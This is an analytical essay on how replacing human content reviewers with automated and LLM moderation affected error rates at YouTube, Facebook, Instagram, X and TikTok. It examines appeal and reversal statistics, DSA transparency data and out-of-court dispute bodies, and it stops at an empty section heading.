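A platform that cuts its reviewers needs another way to handle the doubtful cases they used to decide. In the earlier invented example of 100,000 posts, removing all 900 doubtful cases causes 570 more wrongful removals, and leaving them all up causes 330 more misses. YouTube removed its doubtful cases, while Instagram in effect left up many of its doubtful posts about self-harm.

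The figures don't support a single company-wide preference, although Tubefilter describes Facebook as apparently preferring to remove too little. Facebook's action on hate speech more than doubled in the same quarter, which Rosen attributed to new automation in Spanish, Arabic, Indonesian and Burmese and better detection in English. Action on terrorism rose from 6.3 to 8.7 million items. Even for child exploitation, the count fell by half on Instagram but rose slightly on Facebook. The change in each category seems to have depended on how much of the work software could already do without a reviewer.

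The increase of 13 million in Facebook's hate speech figure may also include content that didn't break the rules. Facebook couldn't always offer appeals that quarter, and Gizmodo found almost none in any category. Users could say they disagreed with a decision, and the company reviewed many of these cases, but this doesn't provide a reversal rate to compare with YouTube's. There are signs that wrongful removals rose in some areas. Facebook restored 533,000 posts it had removed under its terrorism rules, equal to about 6 percent of that quarter's removals under those rules, and 135,000 it had removed under its rules on organised hate. It apparently did so without processing any appeals in either category.

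Facebook also stopped some of its measurements. Rosen wrote that the company had prioritized removing harmful content over "measuring certain efforts", and so could not calculate the prevalence of violent content or adult nudity. Facebook acted on 40 percent less violent content that quarter. Without a prevalence estimate, nobody can say whether users saw more of it or people posted less. Hate speech has a similar gap because Facebook's first worldwide prevalence estimate, 0.10 to 0.11 percent of views, covers the following quarter.

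Moderation wasn't especially good even before platforms cut their reviewers. Shortly before the pandemic, Caitlin Carlson of Seattle University and a colleague reported 300 posts that they believed broke Facebook's rules, and Facebook removed only about half, according to Gizmodo. Some of the rest may have been permissible under a narrower reading of the rules, but Facebook still had its full review staff when it left them up.

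Both companies then brought reviewers back. *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020) quotes a Financial Times interview in which Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, said the additional removals included many videos that broke no rules. According to Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020), Mohan considered trained people especially important for hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation. From July to September 2022, YouTube removed 5.6 million videos, received about 271,000 appeals and reinstated about 29,000 videos (Google, 2022). That reversal rate of 11 percent was less than half the rate before the pandemic, so the return of reviewers can't fully explain the low rate. Better classifiers and changes in who appealed probably contributed.

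Instagram's recovery was faster and more informative. By the third quarter of 2020, the amount of self-harm and child exploitation content it acted on had returned almost exactly to its first-quarter level. Rosen (2020) says in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* that review capacity was still reduced, but that the company gave its remaining reviewers the most sensitive material first. Although Facebook had also improved its software in the meantime, a count that falls when reviewers leave and recovers when some return is stronger evidence that losing reviewers caused the fall than the fall alone. The recovery also suggests that a smaller team can do much of the work if the platform chooses its cases well.

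### Twitter after its sale

Elon Musk bought Twitter, now called X, on 27 October 2022, and most of its workforce left within months through layoffs and resignations. This differed from other cutbacks because Musk also wanted less moderation.

The best staffing figures come from Australia's eSafety Commissioner, a regulator that used its legal powers to demand them. According to eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, X said it had cut its trust and safety staff worldwide by 30 percent, its trust and safety engineers by 80 percent and the moderators it employed directly by 52 percent. The last figure excludes reviewers at outsourcing firms, so it doesn't show how much review capacity X lost in total. The regulator also found that several of X's first answers were wrong or seriously incomplete, and X corrected some of them only after the deadline.

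Over the same period, X's median time to respond to user reports grew by 20 percent for hateful tweets and by 75 percent for hateful direct messages. X relied entirely on user reports, not software, to find hateful conduct in direct messages, so a shortage of staff would plausibly cause longer delays there. A surge in reports could also have lengthened the delays, and eSafety's summary doesn't give the number of reports.

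X also reinstated 6,103 banned accounts between November 2022 and May 2023, a figure eSafety understands to cover only Australian accounts. Of these, 194 had been suspended for hateful conduct. X placed none of the reinstated accounts under additional scrutiny. Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety commissioner, thought that cutting staff while reinstating banned users would almost inevitably make a platform more toxic. She may well be right, but because X did both, the effect of the staff cuts can't be judged separately.

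Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk’s leadership*, measured how hate speech on X changed from January 2022 to June 2023. They collected English posts containing slurs from a fixed list, during randomly chosen five-minute intervals each day. They then used Perspective, a Google classifier, to help discard posts that used a slur without hostility. Of 100 posts checked by hand after this step, 91 were clearly harmful, compared with 44 of 100 before it. They also sampled posts containing common words such as "thing" to measure how much overall activity on the platform had changed.

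By the paper's estimate, the average weekly number of hateful posts on X rose by about 50 percent after the purchase, while ordinary posts rose by 8 percent. Without the worst week, the increase in hateful posts is still 44 percent. Posts with racist slurs increased by 42 percent and posts with transphobic slurs by 260 percent. Likes on hateful posts rose by 70 percent, which contradicts X's claim that engagement with hate had fallen. The comparison with ordinary posts is less certain for likes because the paper's figures are inconsistent. Likes on ordinary posts rose by 4 percent according to the introduction and 24 percent according to the results, while the paper's weekly averages imply 32 percent.

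The increase in hate speech began just before Musk took over, so the staff cuts can't have started it. Hickey and colleagues suggest that users may have anticipated looser moderation, and they decline to attribute the later, sustained increase to any particular decision. Other events could also have contributed. A US election took place two weeks after the purchase, and in April 2023 X removed its written protections for transgender people. That month, a beer advertisement with a transgender influencer also set off a boycott and a wave of abuse. The study can't detect coded hate or hate in other languages, and only 31 percent of posts on X are in English. It also can't distinguish people posting more hate from X removing less of it, and judging the effect of losing reviewers depends on that distinction.

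### Meta loosened its rules before it replaced its reviewers

Meta made its changes in stages, which makes their effects easier to separate. In January 2025, Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global affairs, announced looser rules in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes*. Meta lifted restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender and ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. Its software would keep searching for terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams, but for less severe violations Meta would wait until a user reported them. The company would also require a higher degree of confidence before its software removed anything. Kaplan thought one or two in every ten removals had been mistakes.

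Changes like these affect some of the same statistics as a loss of reviewers, but in a different pattern. The table shows the expected effect of each change on its own, with misses counted under the old rules.

| | Looser rules, higher thresholds | Fewer reviewers, doubtful posts removed | Fewer reviewers, doubtful posts left up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removals | Fall | Rise | Fall |
| Wrongful actions | Fall | Rise | Little change |
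| Misses | Rise | Little change | Rise |

In its enforcement report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta said that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half from the previous quarter. Over the same period, the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 percent of views to 0.07–0.08 percent, and that of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to about 0.09 percent. Meta described these increases as small and linked the second partly to its effort to make fewer mistakes. Prevalence hardly changed for most other types of violation. This is only partly reassuring, because Meta counts violations under its current rules, so the estimates leave out posts that the old rules banned and the new ones allow, however many people see them.

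After that quarter the two changes overlap, because LLMs reportedly took over about half of the review requests during 2025, when the looser rules were already in force. Either change could therefore have caused a later fall in removals or rise in misses. Wrongful suspensions are easier to interpret, because looser rules and higher thresholds should make them rarer. If they really became more common in 2026, the cause is probably the software, the appeals process or the staff cuts.

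Meta kept its automated searches for the most serious violations, so errors could fall overall while getting worse in those areas. The best-known wrongful suspensions of 2026 involve accusations of fraud and child exploitation.

### Wrongful suspensions and "skeleton teams"

*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises cases from a New York Times investigation. Camille Hanson and her husband taught English online from Portugal to nearly a million followers. In March 2026 Meta told her that it would delete her Facebook and Instagram accounts for fraud and deception. She appealed, and Meta sent a final refusal a week later. Athenia Rodney, who has run a Juneteenth organisation in New York for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers seized them. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote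 to Meta staff on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the newspaper intervened.

More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. The complaint is widespread, but some signers may never have lost an account. Without knowing how many accounts Meta suspended and what share it suspended by mistake, neither the petition nor the individual cases can show that errors became more frequent.

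Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the Times raised, and that its newer ones make fewer mistakes than people. If that is correct, these cases are no evidence against the LLM moderators, but they still count against Meta's automation in general, since users can't choose which tool is used on their accounts. The reply also doesn't explain the appeals. Hanson complained partly that she could find no person to correct the mistake, and a better model for first decisions wouldn't have helped her once it was made. Meta banned her in March, and Constantin places the layoffs of people who judged accounts and appeals months later. Those layoffs therefore can't have caused her ban, although Meta had already moved much of its review work to software by the time it banned her.

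The Guardian published Meta employees' accounts of the layoffs' effects inside the company on 25 November 2026. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (bdnews24.com, 2026) reports that layoffs cut some groups by half or two-thirds, leaving what workers called "skeleton teams". Staff said the automated tools miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and quickly remove legitimate posts. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes an employee who repeatedly tried to reach particular teams about a problem and discovered they no longer existed. Another said that even people with a contact at Meta now struggle to reach anyone who can resolve a complicated case.

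These employees can see when a team has vanished or when no one is left to handle a case, which no published statistic would show, but they can't easily estimate an error rate across billions of posts. People who speak to a newspaper may also be unusually dissatisfied, and morale was poor for other reasons. Drawing on a Reuters investigation, Klaric (2026) reports in *The Pulse* that Meta's leaders had decided to shrink teams by 60 percent because of AI before Mark Zuckerberg changed his mind. Some of the confusion may therefore come from a chaotic reorganisation, and a company that replaced reviewers more carefully might avoid it.

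Meta denied any political bias, told the Guardian that its newer systems make fewer mistakes than people on average, and noted that users can appeal. Its claim about average mistakes and what employees said about nuance and smaller languages can both be true.

Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, logged 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the 2025 half-yearly average. But the group can log only the cases it learns of, and it may learn of more as complaints make its campaign better known. The rise is too large to dismiss, but it doesn't measure how Meta's error rate changed.

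Moderation has also reportedly missed harmful content. Harrison Dupré says that Futurism found AI-generated videos of child abuse on Meta's platforms that stayed up even after users reported them, so the policy of waiting for a report can't explain why they weren't removed. It is unknown whether a reviewer, an older classifier or an LLM decided to leave them up.

### Errors during two elections

Wrongful restrictions matter more during an election, when a correction may come too late. On 10 October 2026 the campaign of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, complained to the country's electoral court that Meta was favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* that the campaign alleged Meta had restricted sharing of some of Lula's posts. The campaign also cited comments calling Bolsonaro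 a future prisoner, which Meta's automatic translation had turned into "future president".

The court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. Meta denied favouring anyone and blamed technical errors. The newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported that staff had acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts had been restricted compared with Bolsonaro's, but Bolsonaro's campaign later joined the case with its own complaints. Prosecutors told the court that the errors varied by candidate, which they said undermined Meta's explanation. They also said Meta had not fully explained how its AI treated content about each candidate. Lula won the runoff on 25 October. By early November, the court had not decided whether to fine Meta.

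To satisfy the court, Meta listed 17 measures, including a promise that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Meta evidently regarded prompt human review as a useful safeguard when under court scrutiny. But the promise did nothing for other candidates or for voters, and it did not cover ordinary posts, which were the subject of much of the dispute.

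Brazil's two-hour deadline can also be too long. On 17 October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings coalition, a US protest movement, at the height of a national day of action meant to encourage early voting. The account was down for about 90 minutes, and its administrators couldn't get back into it for several hours. A reviewer could have met the two-hour deadline after the account was already back up.

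Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, first blamed an abnormal burst of posts, shares or comments. A day later, he said that network security systems had detected someone using a Claude tool (Claude is Anthropic's AI model) to read profiles and posts. Both explanations describe software reacting to unusual behaviour on an account. Meta's software probably did this without human approval long before the company began replacing its content reviewers, since automated attacks are too fast and numerous for people to judge one by one. The translation errors in Brazil didn't come from a task that Meta had taken away from reviewers either.

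These cases are better evidence about how platforms correct mistakes than about what happens when they replace reviewers. A person who knew that a large protest was under way could have recognised that a burst of activity was normal and restored the account in minutes. It is less clear whether Meta once had such people on call during elections and then cut them. In 2018 it publicised a "war room" of more than two dozen experts for the elections in Brazil and the United States. It now runs an Election Operations Center, but Wallace gives no staffing figure for it. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, wrote in October 2026 that relying mainly on automated and crowdsourced systems during an election was still "an untested proposition", and that platforms had disclosed little about how they test such systems.

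### How much the missing reviewers explain

Only the 2020 episode supports a fairly confident claim about cause. The reviewers left for an outside reason, the companies traced specific changes to the reviewers' absence, and some figures recovered when they returned. Whether a platform wrongly removed more content or missed more violations depended on how its software handled doubtful cases. A platform that reports fewer wrongful removals after cutting its reviewers may simply be leaving more doubtful content up.

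The size of the damage in 2020 is a poor guide to what would happen today, however, because those companies lost reviewers within weeks and had to rely on classifiers far weaker than current LLM moderators. If Meta keeps its promise to replace people only where software does better, moderation should suffer less on average than it did in 2020, and may improve. The risk is greater for work that the performance test doesn't cover, such as handling an unusual appeal or recognising that a protest explains a burst of posts.

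For X, the evidence links staff cuts more closely to slower responses than to the rise in hate speech. For Meta in 2026, public evidence establishes that serious errors happened and that some users couldn't get them corrected, but not that such errors are more common than when people did more of the work. Meta cites averages and its critics cite individual cases, so they mostly don't address each other's evidence.

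Meta could largely settle the question with data it probably already has. It is automating review of some types of violation sooner than others, so it could publish wrongful actions and missed violations for each type before and after the switch, alongside the same figures for types it hasn't switched yet. This would help separate the effect of automation from that of looser rules that apply to both groups. The comparison would still make the software look better than it is if Meta automates the easiest types first. A fairer test would leave a random share of cases of every type with human reviewers, then have a separate panel judge both sets of decisions without knowing which came from people and which from software.

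## What do appeals reveal about mistakes, and what do they miss?

Outsiders who want to know how often a platform errs usually have to rely on appeals. Appeals can expose errors because the author of a removed post often knows things the platform doesn't, such as what a joke meant, and has a reason to complain if the decision was wrong. They also require less reviewing work, because the platform looks again only at disputed decisions. But users can appeal only the decisions they learn about, many won't bother unless they expect to win, and the second review still has to recognise the mistake.

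### From reversals to errors

Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts, users appeal 5 percent of the removals, and the platform reverses 30 percent of those, restoring 15,000 posts. If the reversals were right, at least 1.5 percent of all removals were wrong, and the share rises to 30 percent if the appealed removals were typical of the rest. Appeals alone don't show which figure is closer to the truth.

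The answer depends on how much likelier users are to appeal a wrongful removal than a justified one. Call that ratio k, let e be the share of removals that were wrong and R the reversal rate, and assume that the platform decides every appeal correctly. Then

R / (1 − R) = k × e / (1 − e).

With a reversal rate of 30 percent, the formula gives these results:

| Wrongful removals are appealed | Share of all removals that were wrong |
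|---|---|
| half as often as justified ones | 46% |
| equally often | 30% |
| 3 times as often | 12.5% |
| 10 times as often | 4.1% |
| 28 times as often | 1.5% |

In the last row, every user with a wrongly removed post appeals. The first row could apply if spammers appeal every removal while ordinary users don't bother, so 30 percent isn't an upper limit. For most rules k is probably well above 1, since people who know they broke a rule have less to gain from appealing. To measure k, a platform must have people judge a random sample of the removals nobody appealed.

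The formula also assumes that the second decision is correct, which may not be true. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* reports that in the second half of 2025, the shopping site SHEIN reversed its original decision in 93.5 percent of the complaints it decided, and Google Shopping did so in 90.3 percent. Sellers may have won many of these cases by correcting a listing or supplying a missing document, in which case the first decision was right when the platform made it.

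A rejected appeal can also hide a mistake, because anyone who counts only appeal outcomes will record the removal as correct. TikTok's software flagged a video in which a fact-checker gave advice on avoiding misinformation about conflict in the Middle East, and TikTok removed it for "violent and criminal behaviour". The fact-checkers appealed and lost, as they describe in Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026). After they published their complaint, TikTok restored the video and admitted a moderation error.

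### What platforms report in the EU

Under the DSA, users have contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms have reversed 30 percent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (February 2026). These almost 50 million corrections benefit users considerably, whatever the underlying error rate.

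Figures for the second half of 2025 vary widely between platforms. The first two columns below come from Maynard. The last is the number of reversals divided by the number of actions each platform reported taking on its own initiative, as collected by Trujillo and colleagues.

| | Complaints | Reversal rate | Reversals as a share of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46% | 2.8% |
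| Instagram | 8.7 million | 40% | 6.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 10% | 0.9% (2.2% without advertisements) |
| Facebook | 6.6 million | 30% | 1.2% |
| Snapchat | 0.13 million | 12% | 0.1% |

The last column is rough because some complaints concern earlier actions and others come from people who wanted a post removed, but it still changes the ranking. TikTok reverses the largest share of complaints, but Instagram reverses more than twice as many decisions as TikTok relative to the number it makes. YouTube and Snapchat reverse similar shares of complaints, although their shares of reversed actions differ at least tenfold.

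The precision figures in DSA reports have faults, but they come closer to a self-graded error rate than the reversal rates in the same reports, because they are at least meant to cover decisions that nobody appealed. Maynard instead calls the reversal rate "the closest thing the DSA gives us" to such a measure.

Facebook's figures for the first half of 2025 are more detailed and include the number of removals under each rule. The percentages below are calculated from Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025).

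| Rule | Removed by software | Appealed | Reversal rate | Restored, as a share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 91% | 2.6% | 94% | 2.5% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 14% | 55% | 7.6% |
| Fraud and deception | 54% | 24% | 54% | 13% |
| Spam | 99% | 3.6% | 27% | 1.0% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 23% | 17% | 4.0% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 21% | 12% | 2.5% |
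| All removals | 81% | 9.5% | 35% | 3.3% |

The cybersecurity and hateful conduct rows show that a reversal rate can be misleading by itself. Appeals succeeded 94 percent of the time for cybersecurity removals and 12 percent for hateful conduct removals, yet Facebook restored the same share of removals under both rules. People appealed only 3 percent of the cybersecurity removals. The rest may have been malicious links whose posters expected an appeal to fail, or harmless links whose posters never noticed the removal.

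Appeals also tended to succeed more often where software had made most of the removals, although spam was an exception. Appeals may correct more mistakes when no person reviewed the original decision. But judging a nude photograph is different from judging an insult, so the difference in success rates could come from the subject matter as well as from automation.

People contest the loss of an account more often than the loss of a post. Facebook closed about 320,000 accounts for fraud and deception in those six months. Users contested 37 percent of these closures and won 36 percent of their complaints, so Facebook restored about one closed account in seven or eight. Across all closed accounts, it restored only 0.8 percent. Most of these were the 106 million accounts closed under "account integrity", many of them presumably fake, with no genuine owner to complain. Including them makes the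 risk to a real user look very small.

Meta also publishes an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions that it later reversed. The rate was 4.1 percent for Facebook and Instagram together. For ordinary Facebook posts, it ranged from 5.9 percent in Slovenian to 24.7 percent in Maltese, and was 10.7 percent in English. Every language had a higher rate than the overall figure, which must therefore include a lot of other material, such as accounts or advertisements, that Meta rarely restores.

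These language figures are a poor guide to accuracy. Irish and Maltese had the weakest results in Google's random audit of Maps contributions, but at Facebook Maltese has the highest overturn rate and Irish one of the lowest, at 6.3 percent. The platforms and material differ, so Facebook's software may be better at Irish than Google's. Irish speakers may also appeal less often, or the second judge may miss more mistakes in Irish. Meta cautions that posts are sometimes restored even though removing them wasn't an error, and that some wrongly removed posts are never restored.

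### The platforms' case that most decisions are right

The platforms can reply that Facebook users left more than 90 percent of removals uncontested and that Meta later reversed only about one automated action in 25. People wrongly penalised have the strongest reason to appeal, so appealed cases should contain a much higher share of errors than the rest. For spam, one would also expect few appeals after a correct removal. Critics who apply the 30 or 40 percent reversal rate for appeals to all removals almost certainly overstate the error rate.

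However, users also stay silent when appealing is difficult or seems pointless. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta's appeals didn't let users add explanations or evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. In the second half of 2025, YouTube imposed 1.5 million suspensions for repeated unfounded complaints. Some of these suspensions are necessary because people do flood complaint systems, but they may also discourage users with a good case from appealing.

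Meta has now made a binding agreement to simplify reporting and appeals within four months of 30 November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). The changes include a reporting tool that users can reach in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. Complaints will probably increase. If many of the new ones are weak, the reversal rate will fall even if the software makes as many mistakes as before.

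A very low error figure can also come from the choice of denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1 percent of the hundreds of billions of items people post each quarter. Of 200 billion items, 0.1 percent would be 200 million. Nearly all posted items were never candidates for removal, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts removals at less than 1 percent of content. If both shares were just under these limits, about one removal in ten would be wrong. The true proportion could be lower or higher because both figures are only upper limits.

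TikTok (2025) wrote that appeals grew along with enforcement in the first half of that year while success rates stayed "broadly stable", and concluded that it had scaled up "without lowering the bar". Stable success rates are reasonable evidence for this if users' willingness to appeal and the standard for granting appeals also stayed the same, because a change in either could hide a change in accuracy.

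Later checks of TikTok's automated decisions are better evidence than appeals because they don't depend on users complaining. They confirmed 97.6 percent of those decisions in the second half of 2025, a figure Global Dating Insights also reported. That leaves 2.4 percent wrong, but the platform's reversals equalled 2.8 percent of its actions. Reversals should be well below errors, since many wronged users never appeal. The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, because they cover different sets of decisions and TikTok may grant some appeals out of leniency. But together they make it hard to accept 2.4 percent as the error rate for all of TikTok's moderation.

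### Second opinions from outside the platform

In the EU, users can also take a dispute to one of eleven certified independent bodies, though platforms don't have to follow their decisions. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, started with a grant from the trust behind Meta's Oversight Board. Its staff judge whether a platform applied its own rules correctly. From April 2025 to March 2026, the centre received more than 24,000 disputes, found about 12,400 eligible and decided 10,285, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

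| Dispute | Decided after seeing the content | Overturned | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform left content up | about 2,160 | 63% | about 1,100 |
| Platform removed content | nearly 600 | 52% | about 1,200 |
| Platform suspended an account | fewer than 150 | 35% | about 5,000 |
| All | 2,907 | 59% | 7,378 |

A default decision means that the platform did not send the disputed content within 30 days and the Centre found for the user without seeing it. It does not show whether the platform was right, because nobody judged that. The platforms' error rate across all decided disputes could therefore be anywhere from 17 percent, if they were right in all 7,378 default cases, to 88 percent, if they were wrong in all of them.

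Reports often count default decisions together with genuine reversals. Writing about the Centre's first report, Courthouse News said that what stood out was how often platforms "got it wrong", with users winning more than three in four cases. *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act*, from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, makes clear that this share included defaults. For cases where staff had seen the content, the Centre's first report put users' share of wins at about two-thirds.

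EU-wide figures have the same problem. The European Commission reported that out-of-court bodies overturned 52 percent of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025, while Maynard gives 85.5 percent for the second half. Most of the increase probably comes from the defaults that followed when the Centre began accepting disputes over suspended accounts in June 2025, since platforms can't plausibly have become so much worse in six months.

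The 59 percent figure comes from cases the Centre actually reviewed, but those cases aren't a random sample of moderation decisions. Users had to know that the Centre existed and think their case worth sending, and the Centre had to obtain the content. Staff can use the user's link to view a post that a platform has left up, but not one that has been deleted. As a result, about three-quarters of the reviewed cases concern possible misses, and almost half concern alleged hate speech that a platform had left up.

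Three organisations that campaign against hate speech supplied more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases. The Centre overturned 68 percent of them, including 84 percent of those from digiQ, a Slovak group that mostly reported hate speech in Slovak. Such groups look for violations that platforms have missed and have good reason to submit clear examples. Without their cases, the Centre would still have overturned roughly 58 percent of decisions to leave content up, so their choice of cases doesn't by itself explain the high rate. The rate for content left up also varied by subject. It was 80 percent for fraud and scams (only 45 cases), 75 percent for violence and crime and 31 percent for alleged misinformation, and the Centre overturned none of the 19 decisions about restricted goods and services.

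For suspended accounts, even the direction of the bias is unclear. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes. If Meta sent the cases where it was surest of its decision, the 35 percent figure is too low. Platforms sometimes say they can't find the post, or send only the user's profile text. They also argue that suspensions for repeated violations fall outside the scheme, which the Centre disputes. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, lists the exchange of case information as one of five problem areas.

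Fees also affect who complains. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) note in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* that users now pay nothing and platforms pay whether they win or lose. An earlier laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec found that outside dispute settlement made moderation more accurate, but complainants in that experiment paid a noticeable fee and recovered it only if they won. Sullivan and colleagues write from experience with a working group of platforms, which have an interest in fewer disputes, but their point about incentives still holds. A fee would deter weak complaints and so raise the overturn rate even if platforms moderated exactly as before, though it would also deter some people with good cases.

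Platforms and outside bodies disagree most about content left up. In the first half of 2025, Facebook received 1.9 million complaints from people who had reported a post and been told it could stay, and it removed about 10 percent of the posts. When the Centre reviewed Facebook decisions of this kind, it overturned 55 percent. The Centre presumably saw stronger cases, but Facebook may also be too reluctant to reverse its decisions. The Centre has made more than 1,000 decisions for the three campaign groups, and it knows of only a handful of cases in which platforms acted on them.

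A small platform's reversal rate can depend almost entirely on which appeals are counted. Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters* lists 153 appeals at Tumblr from people who had reported content. The company approved one, rejected eight and classed 144 as invalid because they didn't contest an earlier decision. The reversal rate is below 1 percent if all the appeals are counted and 11 percent if the invalid ones are excluded. Appeals by reporters also can't reveal violations that nobody reported.

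### When software also decides the appeal

EU law requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints, but platforms can still use software to help make them. In the first half of 2025, Meta's median time to decide a complaint on Facebook or Instagram was 0.9 hours. Software could explain that speed, but so could having enough staff to handle simple cases quickly.

Suppose 20,000 of the 50,000 appeals in the earlier example are justified. Reviewers recognise three-quarters of the justified ones and reject all the others, producing the 15,000 reversals. The platform then gives appeals to an LLM moderator that repeats 70 percent of the first system's mistakes. It grants only 6,000 appeals, and the reversal rate falls from 30 to 12 percent. The platform wrongly removed as many posts as before and now leaves 9,000 more of them down, but the lower reversal rate makes it appear more accurate.

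When software also decides appeals, how often it repeats the original error depends on how much it differs from the system that made the first decision. The same model, given the same post and policy text, will probably make the same mistake again. A stronger model that is also given the user's explanation could correct many of an older classifier's errors, and might do better than a human reviewer who has half a minute. Facebook reversed 55 percent of appealed nudity removals in early 2025, after software had made nearly all of the removals. Whether people or software decided those appeals, they were clearly not just repeating the first decision. Automated review can also be too lenient, which would raise the reversal rate and put violations back online.

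Repeated errors also weaken a safeguard against faulty software. Meta tests a new automated tool by recording what the tool would have done and having reviewers check the results. After launch, Meta monitors the number of actions, the number of appeals and the share of appeals it grants. If these figures look abnormal, engineers may investigate, send a sample of recent decisions to human labellers or switch the tool off.

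This alarm works best for sudden faults, such as the bug that Meta says briefly more than doubled its wrongful removals in late 2025. An error present since launch is harder to notice because the baseline already includes it. If the model deciding appeals has the same fault, the proportion of appeals granted stays low, and the only remaining warning is a surge in the number of appeals. Users may also appeal less if they learn that it doesn't work, which weakens even that warning. Meta also audits random samples of decisions made by software and by reviewers, which can catch errors that appeals miss.

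A falling number of reversals can therefore mean fewer mistakes, a second judge that repeats the original mistakes, or users who have stopped appealing. Checking rejected appeals would help distinguish these causes. In the example, about 14 percent of the appeals that reviewers rejected were justified, compared with 32 percent of those the LLM moderator rejected. Experienced reviewers could easily detect a difference that large by judging 400 randomly chosen rejections, with enough time and without seeing the earlier verdicts.

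## Which failures go undetected without reviewers?

Appeals reveal only the mistakes that penalised users notice and contest. Someone else has to notice other failures, and automation changes who is still able to.

| Who could notice | What they can notice | After software takes over |
|---|---|---|
| The penalised user | Wrongful removals and suspensions | Can still appeal, though perhaps to similar software |
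| A bystander | Violations in public view | Can still report them, though a model may judge the report |
| A victim | Fraud, threats, blackmail | Can still report them, usually after the harm |
| People doing a random audit | Anything a trained person recognises in a single item | Stops unless the platform keeps people for it |
| Nobody | Private material shared among offenders, penalties too slight to feel | Only software looks |

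Even penalised users don't always know about a penalty. In a letter to US senator Chuck Grassley, Meta (2026) describes software that flags adults who may be a danger to teenagers, for example because a teenager has blocked them. In 2025 it flagged more than 265 million Facebook accounts and 135 million Instagram accounts, and Meta took steps to keep them from interacting with teenagers. An adult flagged by mistake may never notice, and so never appeal. Meta may be right to accept many false alarms here, since the restriction is usually mild and the danger is severe. But the letter doesn't give an error rate, and nobody can work one out from user complaints.

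Since January 2025, Meta has waited for a report before acting on less severe violations, so it relies more on bystanders to report them. A report achieves little if the model that assesses it makes the same mistake as the system that left the post up. Victims of fraud often learn of it only after they have paid. OECD's *Meta Sued Over AI-Driven Scam Ads and Child Safety Failures* (2025) describes a lawsuit by the US Virgin Islands alleging that Meta blocks scam advertisements only when its software rates them as highly certain to be scams. If the allegation is true, Meta leaves users to find out which of the doubtful advertisements are scams.

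### Looking less and scoring better

A platform learns whether a post broke a rule only if someone checks the post. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it can make a system appear to improve when review gets worse.

A system with the recall Facebook reported for itself would catch 520 of 1,000 violations. The platform would know only about those 520 and any misses that user reports and audits later uncovered.

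| | Misses uncovered | Known violations | Measured recall | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many reviewers | 80 | 600 | 87% | 52% |
| Few reviewers | 20 | 540 | 96% | 52% |
| No reviewers | 0 | 520 | 100% | 52% |

Reviewers can estimate how many violations a classifier misses by auditing a random sample of the posts it leaves up. If they read a randomly chosen tenth of those posts and find 48 violations, the platform can multiply by ten and estimate 480 misses. User reports don't allow this estimate, because nobody knows what share of violations users report.

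Child-protection statistics depend strongly on who is looking for abuse. US companies must report suspected child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes the reports to police. A 2024 law extended this duty to the enticement and sex trafficking of children. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* records a 158 percent rise in enticement reports and a 323 percent rise in trafficking reports in 2025, and links both to the law. Counts can also fall for reasons unrelated to crime. Souras told Congress on NCMEC's behalf that total reports dropped from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024 after Meta began bundling reports about the same viral content.

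The same gap limits what a classifier learns, so Lykouris and Weng propose sending some posts to reviewers mainly to get labels. Their algorithm keeps a range of plausible values for the average harm of each type of post. When that range is too wide to rule out a serious mistake in keeping or removing the type, the next such post goes into a priority queue. The queue holds only one post at a time, so it can't crowd out ordinary review.

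They prove that the method works well within their model, which assumes that reviewers always judge correctly and that the typical harm of each type of post stays the same. A harmless phrase that becomes a code word breaks the second assumption. The algorithm would already rate posts with the phrase as safe with high confidence, so it would be unlikely to send them for another review.

### When one model checks another

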